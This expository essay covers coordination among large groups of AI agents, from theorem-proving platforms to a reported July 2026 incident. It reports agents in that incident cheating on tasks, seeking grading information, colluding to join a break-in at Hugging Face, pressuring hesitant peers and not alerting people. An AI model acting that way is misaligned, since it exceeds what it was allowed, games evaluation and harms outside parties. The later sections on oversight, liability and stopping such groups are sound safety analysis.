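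The first design was central, with one agent that outlined the text, launched a worker for each theorem and merged the results. It failed on anything longer than a simple paper or a book chapter, because the agent in charge couldn't keep track of enough text. The larger system gave agents fixed roles. Some wrote the statements of theorems, others proved them, and reviewers had to approve each change. Agents reported problems in a shared folder, where other agents picked them up. Another group monitored progress on 340 chosen theorems and definitions to keep the project from drifting into side issues.

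All approved changes had to pass through one queue, and a change might no longer fit the current version by the time it reached the front. Cursor had the same problem with an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, and removed the agent. Both cases show that a group with many independent workers can still depend on one central step.

Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 is a clearer case of a change in organisation making a difference. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from the Columbia University laboratory DAPLab, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. Anthropic then adopted DAPLab's platform, and dozens of agents used it to finish the proof in 11 days.

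Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements with the final goal at the top. An agent can propose that a theorem follows from several simpler ones, prove that step, and leave the simpler statements as open tasks. If T follows from U and V, for example, one agent can prove U while another proves V, and neither has to read the other's proof. T counts as proved once both are done. Agents choose their next task from the graph, and a description of each theorem in ordinary language helps them find results to reuse.

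This arrangement falls between emergent and planned coordination. The graph is a global model with an explicit goal, but agents mostly build it themselves and respond to the gaps others leave. People supplied a one-line statement of the final theorem and occasional priorities, such as finishing a particular part soon. *Prove2Me* (2026) extends the idea to contributors who don't share an employer or a budget. In a small trial, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to prove a well-known theorem about sums of three primes, communicating entirely through the platform.

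Lean doesn't protect agents from a false statement that nobody has tried to prove yet. A proof that a theorem follows from a false lemma can still pass every check, and agents could then spend days trying to prove the lemma. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing through a case, but another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample. After the run, Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems as one project, because the platform had checked each proof separately.

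Working in isolation also led to a lot of repetition. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The whole proof has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Lean's main mathematical library. It is correct, but hard for people to read or maintain. The comparison with the failed attempts isn't a controlled experiment, since the platform changed the division of work, the search tools and the speed of checking at once. However, other developers have chosen a similar structure. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) scheduled thousands of agents based on the dependencies between results, and covered 26 textbooks.

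A search for a new proof has no such graph, because nobody yet knows which steps the proof needs. One Claude agent at Anthropic coordinated about 60 others for a day and a half while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers. Anthropic reports that they failed but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The agents refereed one another's work and proved the result again from scratch. An earlier attempt in the same project had tried 650 ideas without success, but Anthropic did not test whether the coordinator or the extra effort accounted for the improvement.

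The largest team worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 it settled a Millennium Prize problem by proving that the equations allow the speed of a smoothly moving fluid to grow without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The primary account, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), documents the upper level of the organisation in some detail.

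OpenAI's staff divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate only with each other. They asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had received ideas this way. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

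People planned the coordination between groups, but OpenAI does not explain how the agents within a group divided up the work, or whether some of them led others. Agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens. They averaged between eight and nine messages a second for 88 hours. Even at 50 tokens each, the messages would total 135 million tokens, far more than a language model can take in at once, so the agents must have read selectively or relied on summaries. It is unknown whether an orchestrator arranged this or the agents did so themselves, so the case can't count as evidence for either planned or emergent coordination within the group.

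It is also unclear how much the size of the team mattered, because the model was new and stronger than any OpenAI had released, and the company reports no trial in which the same number of agents worked without messages. Willison (2026), in a commentary also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

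The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using Claude and Codex on related problems for almost a year. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours of their progress. It denies that its staff or agents saw their work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that in November the two announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

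## Case reports of unplanned coordination among AI agents, and the safety arguments

Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their coding and mathematics agents to cooperate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated although the company had intended each to work alone. They were among tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched on a test of computer-security skills, each with its own task. Some found that they could leave messages for one another. In about five days, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

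Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices analysing the messages and records of about 1,300 agents for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them were employees of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### From a request for help to a chain of command

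The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Nobody had given them a joint task, but many had tasks that no agent could solve as specified, which the test's designers had included unintentionally. A general way to cheat would have helped all the agents with such tasks.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes. The newcomer complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. If 500 agents were active, an equal share would have been 0.2%. Some recipients delegated parts of their work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that could be traced back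 to the newcomer.

However, only 5% of the messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could sort by type were mainly about coordination. About half shared information or ideas, and a quarter asked for something. The break-in also had different main coordinators. Of 100 agents that joined it during the busiest hour, 97 seemed to want information about how OpenAI would score their work, while only 25 seemed to be following an assignment or a division of labour, and some had both motives. After one agent reported a promising result and another confirmed it, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

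The agents also developed rules for working together. They used "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a proposal, and some shared files had an owner, the only agent allowed to change them. When one owner stopped responding, another agent looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and took over. The owner later thanked it. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan before going ahead, and a third found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold.

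As the board filled up, at least two agents independently thought of personal mailboxes. The first mailbox never received a message, but the idea later spread when agents copied mailboxes they had seen. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys so others could check who had written a message. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

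Some agents put the group ahead of their tasks by running experiments that could end their own runs, and others pressed agents that hesitated. Many noted that the break-in was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One continued partly because its "peers" were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to do so.

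The investigation has important limits. The investigators had too much text to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These reading agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading, which may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. The records cover slightly more than 90% of the investigated agents' activity on the board. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators state that they note every omission important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions.

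They did not study how training had produced the behaviour. According to one OpenAI researcher, the agents had learned to collaborate in certain other settings, so the cooperation, though unplanned, may have come from training. There was also no comparison group. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but they can't tell how much the coordinator contributed.

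Unlike ants, each of these agents could understand the group's problem, propose a solution and read messages from anywhere on the board. They also had similar goals, and about 95% of them were copies of one research model. Their coordination was emergent at first, when each agent was looking for help with its own task, and became partly planned once some of them described a common goal and assigned work. A group launched without an orchestrator can therefore still develop one. But this was one incident, involving a small minority of the agents that OpenAI had launched, and does not show how often such hierarchies form.

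### A swarm or a tribe?

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, the psychologist Michael Morris (2026) argues that the agents behaved like a tribe, not like the swarm described in news reports. Members of a tribe build up shared knowledge instead of only responding to their neighbours. Morris attributes this to three human habits: copying peers, which creates norms; imitating admired members, which creates ideals worth a sacrifice; and preserving the ways of the past, which creates lasting institutions. He finds the same pattern in the agents' commands, risky experiments and proofs of identity.

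"Tribe" does fit this group better than "swarm" in some ways, because the agents handed written notes to their successors and cited precedents, which ants do not do. The difference also matters for anyone trying to stop such a group, since this one had coordinators, while a swarm, as Morris points out, has no leader to remove.

The claim that the agents followed the same steps as human evolution is weaker. The founder handed its notes to a successor about half a day before the first personal mailbox appeared, so at least one way of preserving knowledge came before some basic conventions. The models had also learned from human writing about vetoes, ownership and signatures. They may have applied these familiar ideas to a new situation, which would explain how they did in days what took people thousands of years. Morris also counts the subagents in Anthropic's Claude Research as a swarm, although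 a lead agent directs them.

### Can well-behaved agents form a badly behaved group?

AI safety researchers call an agent aligned if it acts according to the values and preferences of the people it works for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) argues that aligning each agent is not enough, because even capable agents with very similar aims can produce a disastrous result together.

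In a small driving experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. When the two shared a simulated road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for two ordinary copies. The specialised pair failed because each driver followed the rule it had learned and the two rules were incompatible. The simulation was very simple, but the same problem can arise with any convention that works only if everyone shares it.

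An informal experiment in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* suggests another way a group can fail. Agents with separate roles in an organisation each summarised a problem in terms of their own job. Later agents relied on these summaries, and the team settled on a misleading account, which it kept even when better information arrived. A single agent in the same scenario did not drift this way. The article suggests adding an agent that tracks the overall state, which would give the group a global model. Nobody has tested this remedy, and the added agent might also produce misleading summaries.

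Competition can also make good behaviour less common. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and earn nothing, while ten carry on and return with a catch. Suppose that after each warning, a tenth of the captains who turned back decide to fish next time. By the seventh warning, only 48 boats would turn back, even if no captain wanted whales to die.

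A fine could change the captains' decision. If the forbidden catch is worth $1,000 and harbour officials identify one offender in four, a captain who cares only about money will turn back if the fine is above $4,000. This works only if someone can tell whose boat it was. Bariach and Law therefore want developers to put as much effort into the conditions and incentives that agents share as into the agents themselves.

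Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose such conditions in detail. Agents would trade services inside a controlled market, with every agent's identity tied to a legal owner. The market would keep tamper-resistant records, charge agents for costs they impose on others, and require a deposit before risky work. If activity became unusual, automatic circuit breakers would first slow particular agents and then, if necessary, pause all non-essential activity. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that careful agents may be slower and more expensive, and so lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more.

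These proposals are mostly untested as a package. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes markets that people design from those that arise spontaneously, and markets sealed off from the human economy from those connected to it. The July group arose spontaneously and wasn't sealed off, because OpenAI had intended to keep the agents separate and had designed no rules for a group. A company can't rely on market rules alone if agents can meet outside the market.

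The July incident is also weaker evidence for the argument than it seems. Many of the agents were looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board, so this was not a group of well-behaved individuals. The group mainly gave them more ways to misbehave and more reasons to continue. Experiments on collective bias are better evidence, because the bias appeared in groups whose members had no detectable preference when tested alone.

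Individual behaviour can still protect a group. In Vaid's coding experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 always reported the faulty test, even after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. This suggests testing how agents behave after their peers have broken a rule, as well as when they are alone. Tomašev and colleagues also make individual alignment a condition for entering their market, so the disagreement is mostly about how much effort to spend at the individual and group levels.

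Hammond and colleagues also consider whether a group can have goals of its own. Under their modest test, a group has a goal if assuming so helps predict what it will do. In early 2025 they knew of no example among advanced AI agents. The July group arguably passes this test, since an agent's own task does not explain why it would end its run to get information for others. A group can pass without having a mind, as a termite colony does when it builds a mound.

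### The dangers of a single planner

Central planning seems to avoid these problems because somebody chooses the goal and assigns the work, but if the planner stops, the whole group may stop too. If the planner's goal or map is wrong, as with the warehouse map that was one column out, every agent may act on the same mistake. Whoever controls the planner also controls everything the agents can do.

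The risk that a single failure disables the whole system is the easiest to reduce. Some robot teams can replace a failed leader, and Microsoft divided its network among several controllers. Removing the planner also doesn't remove every shared weakness. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents with the same training may fail together. A decentralised group of copies, like most of the July agents, can therefore still fail because of one flaw that every member shares.

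Agents that coordinate without a plan can also pursue a mistaken aim together. Agents on the message board shared a false assumption about how OpenAI would grade them, and hundreds worked for days on a problem that did not exist. If a planner had made this mistake, someone who noticed could have corrected it in one place. Here, a correction would have had to spread through the same board as the error. Central checking can also catch workers' mistakes, and Kim and colleagues estimated that errors were amplified least in teams with an orchestrator. But a checker that shares the workers' false assumption will approve the mistakes that follow from it.

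Backup computers do not help against concentrated power, since the same people may control the backups. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their market has this weakness. It needs a central directory of identities and somebody who can impose a pause, and a company, a government or the agents themselves might capture either one. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the experiments on collective bias, would divide the authority among institutions with different powers, as in financial markets. Otherwise, he expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms.

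Decentralisation does not necessarily spread power evenly either. The July coordinator gained influence without anyone appointing it, and agents in a market can have very unequal abilities. Baronchelli describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with a stronger model as the seller's agent and $38 with a weaker one. People with weaker agents rated the fairness of their deals about as highly as everyone else, but they could not see the price a better agent would have obtained.

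Hammond and colleagues note that their report almost entirely leaves out the benefits of groups of agents, such as greater robustness and a wider distribution of AI's advantages. A fair comparison would include these benefits and set a well-designed market against a well-designed planner, rather than either against the other's worst case.

### Responsibility

When a system with a central planner causes harm, the planner is usually the obvious place to start investigating. Somebody chose its goal, somebody runs it, and a record of its assignments can show whether the harmful action came from the plan or from a worker agent that departed from it. Tracing the action does not settle who should pay for the harm, because the company that built the model and the company that used it may blame each other.

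When an emergent group causes harm, there may be no single decision that led to it. Hammond and colleagues explain that legal liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or could reasonably have expected it, perhaps nobody is liable. Courts have decided few cases about what people ought to expect of AI agents. After July 2026, however, a company that launches thousands of similar agents will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen unplanned cooperation.

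The law already has ways to deal with harm that several parties cause together. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full amount from any one of them. If agents belonging to three companies cause $90,000 of damage, the victim can claim all of it from one company, which must then seek contributions from the other two. Tomašev and colleagues also point to company law, which can hold a firm responsible without identifying the employee at fault. Both approaches require each agent to have a known owner, so Tomašev and colleagues want identities to cover agents that other agents create.

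The July case was simpler in this respect because one company had launched all the agents. Agents that bargain for different owners raise a problem that identifying them doesn't solve. Baronchelli cites a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Each seller had authorised its own program to set prices, but none had agreed to the pattern that kept them high, so identifying every owner would not reveal an agreement between them.

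### Inspection and stopping

If a planner writes down its goal and assignments, people can read them before work starts. An emergent group's rules may be just as easy to read, but an inspector also has to look at how the agents interact. Tomašev and colleagues argue that groups of agents could be easier to govern than one very powerful model, because people can see the messages between agents but not a model's internal processes.

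The investigation of the July incident partly supports them. The messages survived, and outsiders could reconstruct much of what had happened. But reading 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take one person about 580 hours, and many made little sense without context. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse a few days of activity. Such laborious inspection after the event can help people assign blame and improve the next system, but it can't prevent the harm.

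In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the business scholar Tom Davenport (2026) concludes that large groups of agents should be illegal and estimates that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. No experiment supports that exact number, but the difficulty grows quickly with the size of the group. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might communicate, while 1,200 form 719,400. If the 1,200 were arranged in a hierarchy where each agent below the top could contact only its supervisor and its own subordinates, there would be 1,199 links to watch. Limiting which agents may contact each other could therefore achieve part of what Davenport wants without banning large groups, provided that the agents cannot find another channel.

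A centrally planned group looks easier to stop than an emergent one, which has no planner to switch off. The operator also needs a way to reach the workers, because they may continue with their last instructions after the planner is off. Tomašev and colleagues point out that stopping one agent is not enough if it has already delegated work to others, so the system has to keep track of every task that agents pass on.

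In the July incident, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the break-in, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. Because so many agents stopped together, the drop does not show whether removing the coordinators alone would have been enough to cause it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

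The messages also outlasted the agents that wrote them, and a later set of agents found the board and adopted the earlier group's method of signing messages. Erasing the messages would not have been enough either. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July, but when it restarted its tests the next day, new agents were communicating again within about 20 hours. To stop a group that coordinates through traces, operators may have to stop the agents, remove the traces and change whatever made cooperation attractive.

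Someone must also have the authority to order a stop, which brings back the problem of concentrated power. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent overseers who can intervene. If any of five overseers can order a pause, and each orders one by mistake on 1% of days, agents will face a mistaken pause on about 5% of days, assuming the mistakes are independent. Requiring two overseers to agree would reduce this to about 0.1%, but it would also delay the response to a real emergency.
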